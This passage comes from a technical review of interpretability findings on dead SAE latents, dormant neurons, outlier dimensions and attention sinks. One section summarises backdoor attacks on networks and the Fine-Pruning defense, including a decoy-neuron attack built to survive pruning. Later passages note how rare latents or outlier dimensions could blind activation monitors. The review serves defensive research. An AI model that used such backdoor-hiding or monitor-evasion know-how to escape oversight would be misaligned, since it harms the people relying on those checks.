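where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The result is about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 1 and about 30% when γ is 8. It never exceeds one half, because random directions point toward the average as often as away from it. A TopK SAE can lose many more, since the same K latents may have the largest numbers on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the dead shares well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top K.

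Latents also die later in training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic study of SAEs on a one-layer transformer, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that more latents died when the learning rate was high, batches were small or many tokens came from the same text.

### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by giving them new weights, which they called resampling. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one of these inputs for each dead latent, with probability proportional to its squared loss. They set the latent's decoder column to the direction of that input. They gave its encoder row the same direction but a fifth of the usual length, so that the latent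 would at first fire weakly and only on similar inputs.

Resampling moves unused latents to the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. It lowered the total loss and increased the number of probably interpretable latents, although each round caused a spike in the loss.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used a gentler method at OpenAI. They added a term to the loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE missed:

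L + α‖e − ê‖²

L is the ordinary loss, e is the reconstruction error, and ê is an attempt to rebuild that error from dead latents alone. According to the 2024 version of the paper, a latent counted as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, ê typically used the 512 dead latents with the largest values, and α was 1/32. The extra term increased training compute by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder column, and they attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to the two changes together.

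Simon and colleagues point out that the auxiliary loss still sets negative numbers to zero, so a latent that is below zero on every token gets no training signal from it either. In their experiments, the loss mostly kept more latents from dying. A latent stuck below zero recovered only when the SAE's constant vector moved toward the average activation and canceled the offset, which was very slow when the offset was large. On artificial data with γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps.

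The remedy is to set the constant vector to the center of the activations before training. On ESM3, another protein model, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centering. Bricken and colleagues had already centered their SAEs this way, but later work did so inconsistently because nobody had explained when it was necessary. Centering isn't always enough. In Evo 1, a DNA model, almost all the variance lies along four directions, and 58% of the latents stayed dead until Simon and colleagues also equalized the variance across directions.

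### How many latents are dead

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in large SAEs could be dead without countermeasures, and they cited an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own largest SAE, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, which is still more than a million. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported less than 1% dead latents without reviving any. Their new setup copied the decoder into the encoder at the start and raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, but they did not test every change separately.

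In the more recent comparison by Simon and colleagues, the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%, depending heavily on the network. They could train an SAE without dead latents for every language model they tried, but for many protein and vision models, even the best settings left most latents dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. With 64 active latents per text, 29% of the 9,216 latents were dead, and the auxiliary loss cut this to 0.4%. For language models, then, a large share of dead latents is now usually a sign of a poor training setup.

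*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that the number of dead latents increases when L0 is very low, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for counting a latent as dead.

### Latents that almost never fire

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the latents in one of their dictionaries fell into two groups, one firing on around 1 in 100,000 tokens and the other on around 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. The researchers named the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and judged it to be an artifact of SAE training.

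The results in Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) seemed to conflict with this. About 60% of the SAE's 16,384 latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions were unrelated. A single input made 95% of them fire. The same encoder direction appeared in an SAE trained from different random starting values, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something true about the model, but couldn't find a meaning for it. When Nanda trained another SAE whose latents had to be perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one.

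A commenter proposed that the rare latents were still dying. On this account, the sparsity penalty pushes a useless latent's encoder toward the direction that makes it fire least. The activations determine that direction, so latents with different starting values end up at the same one. If that direction is ruled out, they move to the next best one. The explanation also fits an observation by Bricken and colleagues that longer training killed more of the rare latents. It fits Nanda's training record less well, because the rare latents had started to fire more often late in training.

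Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024), in the February *Circuits Updates*, identified the shared direction. The rare latents put nearly all their encoder weight on a few of the transformer's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracts its constant vector before encoding, these neurons contribute an almost fixed amount on every token. Weights on them can therefore act as a negative offset that keeps the latent from firing. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the sparsity penalty had suppressed the latents before they learned to represent anything useful.

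This is good evidence that the cluster carries no concept. The shared direction depends on a real property of the activations, which is why it recurs between runs, but in these latents that property serves only to prevent firing. Nanda also found that the latents hardly mattered for the reconstruction, since the SAE preserved 92% of the model's performance with them and 91% without them. Gao and colleagues saw no such cluster in their SAEs, but this is little evidence about its cause, because their auxiliary loss acts on any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens and would probably have broken up the cluster.

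A rare latent is not necessarily meaningless. Nanda reset all latents that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, and acknowledged that this prevented the SAE from learning features that are that rare. Bricken and colleagues found that the two groups often overlap in large dictionaries with a strong penalty. In those cases, they could separate the groups only by also looking at each latent's offset and how well its encoder matched its decoder.

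### What silence shows about frequency

Suppose a latent fires on a share p of tokens, and whether it fires on one token is independent of the others. The chance that it stays silent on N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens has about a 5% chance of staying silent on N tokens when pN is about 3. So if a latent has been silent on N tokens, a researcher can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 3/N. For 10 million tokens, the bound is 3 in 10 million. A latent that fires once per 100 million tokens would be silent on a sample of that size about 90% of the time, and the researcher would count it as dead.

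Definitions of a dead latent differ widely in how many tokens the latent must go without firing. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens to give rare features time to fire, and warns that counts from a single batch often mark such features as dead.

| Source | Silent tokens or samples | Upper bound on frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
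| Bricken and colleagues | about 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* | 10 to 50 million | 30 to 6 in 100 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 30 in 100 million |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1 million | 300 in 100 million |

The bounds are too low for ordinary text, because the tokens in a document are not independent. For example, a sample might contain 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a latent might fire on 100 tokens of every document about a certain disease. If the latent never fires in the sample, the disease probably appears in fewer than 3 in 10,000 documents. The latent's frequency could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 tokens, which is 100 times the bound for 10 million independent tokens. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces this problem.

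Larger dictionaries make it harder to tell rare latents from dead ones. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on 1 in 500,000 tokens, and many fire far less. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for their GPT-4 SAEs grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At a fixed L0, each latent in a dictionary 16 times as large therefore gets only about 38% as many firings to learn from. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because latents would eventually have almost nothing to learn from. Yet rare concepts are a main reason to build large dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more and rarer features as they increased dictionary size, with no sign that they had found them all.

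### Neurons that never fire

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when they are inactive, which makes it easy to tell whether one fires. On more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, law, medicine and online discussion, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

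Voita and colleagues point out that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. This is plausible because many live neurons in the same part of the network detect a single word in its various forms, such as "weather" with and without a capital, and a detector for a word missing from the sample would look dead. The largest model had 5,351 of these live single-word detectors.

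Neurons in most recent models almost never output exactly zero, so researchers need another definition of a dead neuron. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) counted a neuron as dead if it was barely active and further training would hardly have changed its weights. In Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons met this definition, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer met it. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so it is unlikely that many of them specialize in one of these kinds of text.

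Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to Muon, the method used to train both models. Muon can give very small updates to neurons whose gradients are already small, so these neurons fall further behind until they contribute almost nothing. When they evened out the updates in models of their own, no neurons died, which suggests that dead neurons are a by-product of training rather than a store of rare knowledge. There is weaker evidence that dead neurons make a model perform worse. One of the corrected methods lowered the loss of a model with 340 million parameters, but a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained the same way had a slightly lower average benchmark score than one trained with Muon (55.5 against 56.0).

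Some training methods silence neurons deliberately. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalizes neuron activity so that models run faster. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons did not fire during a training step of about a million tokens. That is a much weaker standard than Voita's 20 million tokens, and many of these neurons may fire in the next step.

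### Backdoors in dormant neurons

A silent neuron matters for security if somebody else trained the network. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger and work normally otherwise. The user's test data contains no triggers, so neurons that serve only the backdoor look dead.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes rarely active neurons to defend networks against backdoors. The paper tested three image and speech networks with backdoors. One identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a chosen person, another misclassified spoken digits when the audio contained a noise pattern, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. The defender runs the network on clean data, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removes the least active first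 until accuracy begins to fall. The first removals had no effect. Later ones disabled the backdoor with little effect on accuracy on clean inputs. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the attacks succeeded on 0%, 13% and 35% of triggered inputs, compared with 77 to 99% before.

They then designed an attack to defeat the defense of deleting dormant neurons. The attacker first removes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and puts the removed neurons back as decoys that stay inactive on clean data. The defender then deletes the decoys, but the backdoor remains. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

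The final version of the defense removes dormant neurons and then trains the network a little more on clean data. This further training, called fine-tuning, is often not enough alone. Neurons that are silent on clean data receive no updates from it, for the same reason that dead latents don't learn, so a backdoor in dormant neurons can survive. After pruning, any surviving backdoor has to share neurons with ordinary behavior, and fine-tuning can then change it. Liu and colleagues report these success rates for the attacks:

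| Task | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech | with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs | with decoys | 90% | 42% | 37% |

The combined defense lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues could not rule out an attack that survives both steps. They tested only convolutional networks, so they did not know whether the defense would work for language.

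Pruning inactive neurons to remove backdoors may not carry over directly to language models. Liu and colleagues pruned a late layer, but Voita and colleagues found no dead neurons in the second half of OPT. A defender could still prune the least active neurons there, but this would also remove some that the model uses for ordinary text. If better training methods eliminate dead neurons, a backdoor will have to share neurons with normal behavior from the start.

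The Muon optimizer offers an innocent explanation for the dead neurons in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2. But their silence on web text, code and mathematics doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a neuron that responds only to a secret trigger would be silent on those datasets too. Removing these neurons would be a low-risk precaution if tests confirmed that the model's ordinary abilities don't suffer, but it would not show that the model is free of backdoors.

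### Whether dead latents are safe to drop

The case for dropping dead latents is stronger, because a latent that never fires adds nothing to any reconstruction. Many are dead from the start because of their random initial weights, before the SAE has learned anything about the network. An SAE can still be useful when most of its latents are dead. Google DeepMind's *Activation Steering with SAEs* (Conmy and Nanda, 2024) used a GPT-2 XL SAE in which most of the 131,072 latents were dead. One live latent represented anger, and adding its direction to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively than an earlier method did.

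When latents die, the SAE misses features it could have learned with them. Simon and colleagues checked which of 187 known biological concepts their ESM3 SAEs had captured. With 8,192 latents, an ordinary SAE captured 73 and a centered one captured 127. A centered SAE with only 2,048 latents captured 100. Centering may have helped in ways other than reducing dead latents, but the comparison shows how much an SAE with many dead latents can miss. Deleting the dead latents would lose none of the missed concepts, since the SAE never learned them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that ESM3 doesn't represent those concepts.

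Evaluations can miss latents that fire rarely. Automated interpretability scoring needs examples of a latent firing, and Bricken and colleagues dropped latents with fewer than 20 examples in total. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would give only about ten examples in the 100 million tokens they used to display latents. Such cutoffs remove few latents from a small dictionary but could remove many from a large one. Weighting examples by how often they occur in real text also causes a problem. Bricken and colleagues found that nearly all the weight then falls on tokens where the latent doesn't fire, so a description can score well by almost always predicting zero.

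If researchers train an SAE on web pages and apply it to conversations with an assistant, a latent that was dead on the web pages might fire often in the conversations, because firing frequency depends on the text, as it does for dense latents. The 3/N bound does not rule this out because it holds only for text like the sample. Researchers who delete dead latents to save memory should therefore count firings on the kind of text they intend to monitor.

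Recounting how often latents fire can't recover a concept for which the SAE never formed a latent. A feature that appears once per 100 million tokens of web text occurs about 80 times in the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used to train their SAEs, and about 400 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train the largest SAE by Gao and colleagues. The SAE may never learn this feature, even if it appears in every conversation that a monitor later has to check.

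## Coordinates with outsized values

Most coordinates of an activation vector have values of similar size, but in many networks a few are far larger than the rest on almost every token. Researchers call these outlier dimensions, as distinct from massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens. Analysts often remove or rescale outlier dimensions before comparing activations, because one such coordinate can outweigh hundreds of others. This is reasonable for some comparisons, but many language models predict text much worse without these coordinates, and since 2025 there has been good evidence of what some of them do.

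### How one coordinate can dominate a similarity score

Researchers often measure how alike two tokens are by the cosine similarity of their vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so each coordinate contributes its own term to the score. Suppose two unrelated vectors have 768 coordinates. One coordinate is 50 in both vectors, and the other 767 are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The products of those 767 coordinates mostly cancel, while the shared coordinate adds 50 × 50 = 2,500. The squared length of each vector is about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.77, but it would be about 0 without the shared coordinate.

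If the coordinate were 50 on every token, all scores would rise together and their ranking would mostly stay the same. The distortion is worse when the coordinate varies. With the other 767 coordinates unchanged, the score drops to about 0.30 if the coordinate is 10 in one of the two vectors, and to −0.77 if it is −50. A coordinate that varies this much also dominates the direction of greatest variance, which one class of dense latents tracks.

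In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the similarity between tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the largest contributor had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In layer 11 of BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, removing one coordinate produced similarity scores that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original scores. Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". Many of them responded mainly to periods or to the first position in the input.

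Their remedy was to standardize each coordinate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over many tokens. After standardizing, every coordinate has mean zero and the same variance, so none can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the similarity scores with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are, and found that standardizing brought the scores closer to the ratings in almost every layer of the four transformers they tested. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. After standardizing, these layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of meaning came from the similarity measure.

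Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero, in one late layer at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. This result seemed to justify treating those coordinates as a nuisance.

### Damage from switching outliers off

A few months earlier, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had found in *BERT Busters* (2021) that BERT depends heavily on such coordinates. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both the factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. The base version of BERT had two, numbered 308 and 381. Switching both off in all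 12 layers meant setting 48 parameters to zero, out of 110 million in the model.

Switching off the outsized coordinates raised BERT's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability it gave to the right word fell from about 10% to about 1%. Switching off two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31. Switching off the outsized coordinates also raised the loss of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 1.99 to 7.85, and lowered BERT's score on a sentence similarity test from 88.8 to 44.7.

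The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kovaleva and colleagues found that switching off the coordinates in the last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Timkey and van Schijndel changed only one late layer at a time, so there were few later layers to disturb. Size alone does not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead switched off the model's 24 largest biases along with their factors, the loss rose only to 3.42. The outliers differed in that they recurred at the same coordinate in layer after layer.

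However, setting a coordinate to zero doesn't show why the coordinate matters. If its value is normally close to 180, later layers have never received a zero there. The damage may then come from removing a constant they depend on rather than from losing information about the text. Replacing the coordinate with its average would distinguish between these explanations, but both studies used zero.

### The link to word frequency

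Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment over five training runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). Without the two coordinates, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4% on a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's attention also stopped concentrating on the same few tokens.

The size of both coordinates correlated with how often a token appears in BERT's training text. For coordinate 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also hurt performance most. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but removal hurt performance most in the late ones. Frequency therefore explains the importance of 381 better than that of 308.

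To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on ordinary text with a separator token after each sentence, and it lost 12.7 points on the benchmark when they switched off its most important outlier. The second, trained with about a tenth as many separators, lost 31.8 points. For the third, they replaced many occurrences of common words in the training text with rare words, and it lost at most 2.4 points. This suggests that uneven word frequency helps produce damaging outliers. But the altered text also made the third model worse overall, which they acknowledge could explain part of the difference.

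They also found outliers in a vision transformer but none in models trained on proteins or audio. They attribute the absence to those two models' small vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

### Why compressed models keep outliers in higher precision

Engineers ran into outlier dimensions when they tried to shrink large models. Converting 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers saves memory, but leaves only the whole numbers from −127 to 127. The simplest method spaces these evenly, with 127 representing the largest absolute value present. If that value is 60, each step is 60/127 ≈ 0.47, and every value with magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero. A single outlier can therefore erase much of the information in the other coordinates.

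Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied this problem in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a size of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 extreme values, all in six coordinates.

Setting the outlier coordinates to zero, at most seven per model, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and converted the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits. For the largest model, perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with the simplest 8-bit method and 12.45 with the mixed-precision method.

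The jump in perplexity after zeroing the outliers is much better evidence that a network uses them than the rounding problem is. Outliers would reduce the precision of their neighbors even if the network ignored them.

### A constant push toward common words

None of these studies explained what the coordinates contribute to a prediction. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues explained this for the last layer of several models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025). They had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 100-word passages from Wikipedia. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its median size over all passages was among the top 1% of values in the layer. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers.

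| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
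| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the outlier coordinates made the first five models' predictions less accurate but more varied, because the models predicted common words less often. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier coordinates and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

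A token's final score is a sum over coordinates, so Macocco and colleagues could separate what the outliers add from what the rest add. In Pythia, the outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", even in passages where the model goes on to predict "States". This multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token that gets no such boost. The outliers thus favor common words by default, and the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh them when such a word does not fit.

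Pythia's training history shows that a model can overpredict common words without many outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia already did so with only one. Many more appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and from then on removing them reduced accuracy.

The last three models in the table don't fit this account. OPT and Gemma 2 perform almost as well without their outliers, and Stable LM predicts fewer different tokens without them. BERT doesn't fit either, since Puccetti and colleagues found that it predicted common words more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier may explain this. Their result describes a common use of outlier dimensions in the last layer, but these dimensions may not have the same role in every model or layer.

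### Measurements from 2026

Outlier sizes now differ widely between models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 versions of open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation was between about 100 and 1,000 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models but about 700,000 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, had largest activations 14 to 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size.

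Chen and colleagues recorded the single largest value in each model. Their figures show that a fixed cutoff such as 6 no longer works for every model, since the median coordinate was 31 in the Gemma 3 27B vector with the most extreme value. The largest value may be a massive activation at one token, so the figures do not show how many outlier dimensions a model has.

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) examines a related constant, the average activation that enters an MLP. In Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, this average vector b keeps most neurons off. On an average token, a neuron with input weights w receives w·b plus a learned bias, and w·b was typically about 50 times as large as the bias. (A similar product can leave an SAE's latents dead from the start.) When Tuomi removed the average's direction from the residual stream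 at one layer, about nine times as many neurons fired strongly. Removing an equal amount along a random direction had little effect.

Tuomi also weakened the constant without editing any activations, by using a prompt that repeats one token. With such a prompt, normalization shrinks the constant to a fraction of its usual size. In layer 24 of Phi-2, the share of positions at which a typical neuron fired then rose from 9% to 79%. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from putting the network into an artificial state.

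The average vector partly overlaps with the outlier dimensions. In Phi-2's last layer, the 20 largest outlier dimensions hold 10 to 23% of the average vector's squared length, compared with 0.8% expected by chance, but they include only two to five of its 20 largest coordinates. Removing them would therefore leave most of the average vector in place. The overlap may be larger in models with strong massive activations, because their average vector concentrates on the coordinates where those activations occur.

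### Where outliers come from

It is surprising that such large values are confined to single coordinates. Apart from small details of normalization, a transformer would compute the same function if someone rotated its residual stream and adjusted every matrix to match. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction. In a 768-dimensional vector, a feature of size 50 would then add only about 50/√768 ≈ 1.8 to a typical coordinate.

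In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested possible causes of outliers on models with 200 million parameters. Outliers still appeared when normalization treated all coordinates alike. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against the idea that outliers protect it from rounding errors. Models trained with random rotations built into the residual stream performed as well as the original and had no outliers there.

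Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outsized values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that treats individual coordinates as special because it rescales each parameter's update separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares Adam with plain gradient descent in a thought experiment. If someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back, plain gradient descent gives the same network as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that rescales updates in rotated coordinates to reduce outliers.

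Normalization also contributes to outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found outliers with every type of normalization it tested, but far weaker ones when normalization layers were replaced with other ways of keeping training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, the designs with and without normalization layers both reached a perplexity of 13.9. The outlier findings are compatible with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who changed the form of normalization but never removed it.

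*S2D* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that the dominant directions in a network carry meaning, but that their extreme sizes are mostly by-products of optimization and not functionally necessary. The experiments support the claim that a network can learn to work without outliers, but they don't show that a network trained in the usual way can lose them without harm. When Kovaleva and colleagues switched off BERT's two outliers before training it on a task, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. Switching them off after that training lowered scores by up to 44 points, because the rest of the network had no chance to adapt.

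The rotation experiments also do not show whether the signal itself disappeared. A rotation spreads a large constant over all coordinates, so a search for extreme coordinates no longer finds it, but the network may still use it.

### When to standardize

Standardizing is legitimate when the aim is to compare what tokens mean. It doesn't change the network, and Timkey and van Schijndel used human ratings to show that it can make the comparison more accurate. An outside check like this is useful because standardizing also gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as all the others.

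Subtracting the average is misleading when the aim is to explain what the network outputs. In Pythia's last layer, it would remove most of the push toward "the" and make the model's predictions look more varied than they are. In Phi-2, an explanation of why a neuron stays off would also omit the constant that keeps it off. Tuomi accepts subtracting the average for many analyses but argues that it must be added back when explaining outputs. Researchers can standardize a copy of the activations for comparisons and use the original values to explain predictions.

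Very little research connects outlier dimensions to safety. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that an attacker could degrade a model by changing very few weights, and that the damage might go unnoticed for a while because the model would not fail completely. They did not test such an attack, but they recommend checking a deployed model's file against a trusted checksum. The experiments on outliers have measured word prediction, compression and standard benchmarks, not deception or responses to harmful requests.

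The similarity results suggest a risk for monitors that flag activations with high raw cosine similarity to known bad examples. A few outlier dimensions could determine the score, and the monitor might respond to punctuation or position instead of content. Standardizing should reduce this risk, but no one has published a measurement of how often the problem affects real monitors.

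## Extreme activations and attention on the first token

Many attention heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. The same token usually has massive activations, a few values that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. The first token passes on almost no information about the text, but models trained in the usual way fail without its extreme values, and the share of attention that a head gives it shows whether the head is active. Researchers who study attention still often ignore the sink because it seems to do nothing.

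### Attention that seems to do nothing

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark and colleagues studied the 144 attention heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph. A 128-token passage has two separators, so they would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

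In one BERT head, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", meaning it changes nothing, which a head uses when its function does not apply. They also measured how strongly BERT's loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. For weights on separators, the response becomes very small from layer 5 on, the same layer where attention to separators becomes high. When they tested which grammatical relations each head tracks, they ignored special tokens and found the most-attended word among the rest. Ignoring special tokens made little difference to accuracy for most heads.

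Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that researchers should also look at what the attention carries. A head's output for token i is

yᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head computes from that token. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone. BERT's separators had large weights but short vectors (the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens), so they contributed little to the output.

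A small example shows how this works. Suppose a head scores ten tokens, giving 6 to the first and 0 to each of the other nine. The softmax function turns scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the first token's weight is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9e⁰) ≈ 403 / 412 ≈ 0.98

Suppose the first of ten tokens gets about 98% of the attention and each of the other nine gets about 0.24%. If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 10, the first token contributes about 0.1 to the output, and the other nine together contribute at most 0.22, even if they all point the same way. The head is therefore almost switched off. Without the first token, the other nine could produce an output of length 10. If one of the nine then scores 10 instead of 0 with the first token present, it takes 98% of the attention and the head switches on.

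The example also shows that removing the sink can have a large effect even when small changes to its score do not. Lowering the score from 6 to 5 still leaves the sink with 94% of the attention. Removing the sink raises the combined share of the other nine tokens from 2% to 100%, so the head adds about 46 times as much of their content to the residual stream.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with a start token always in first place, then tested them without it. The share of heads with a strong sink fell from 91% to 0.05%. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability the model gave to the right next token dropped from about 7% to 0.05%. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whatever token came first.

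### How a spike becomes a sink

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur at the first token and at the first period or newline, in only two dimensions. Neither is among the ten outlier dimensions that the researchers found in this model.

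Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values, which they call spikes, from layer to layer in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes the spikes into the residual stream. The following layers add typically hundreds or thousands of times smaller values to the same coordinates, so the spikes stay nearly constant. Close to the end of the network, the MLP in layer 31 cancels the spikes by writing similar values with the opposite sign.

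The MLP can produce such large values because it multiplies two linear functions of its input. It normally passes one of them through a curved function first, but for spike tokens this step changes almost nothing. The output is then quadratic in the input, and for a spike coordinate k, a single direction s dominates it:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

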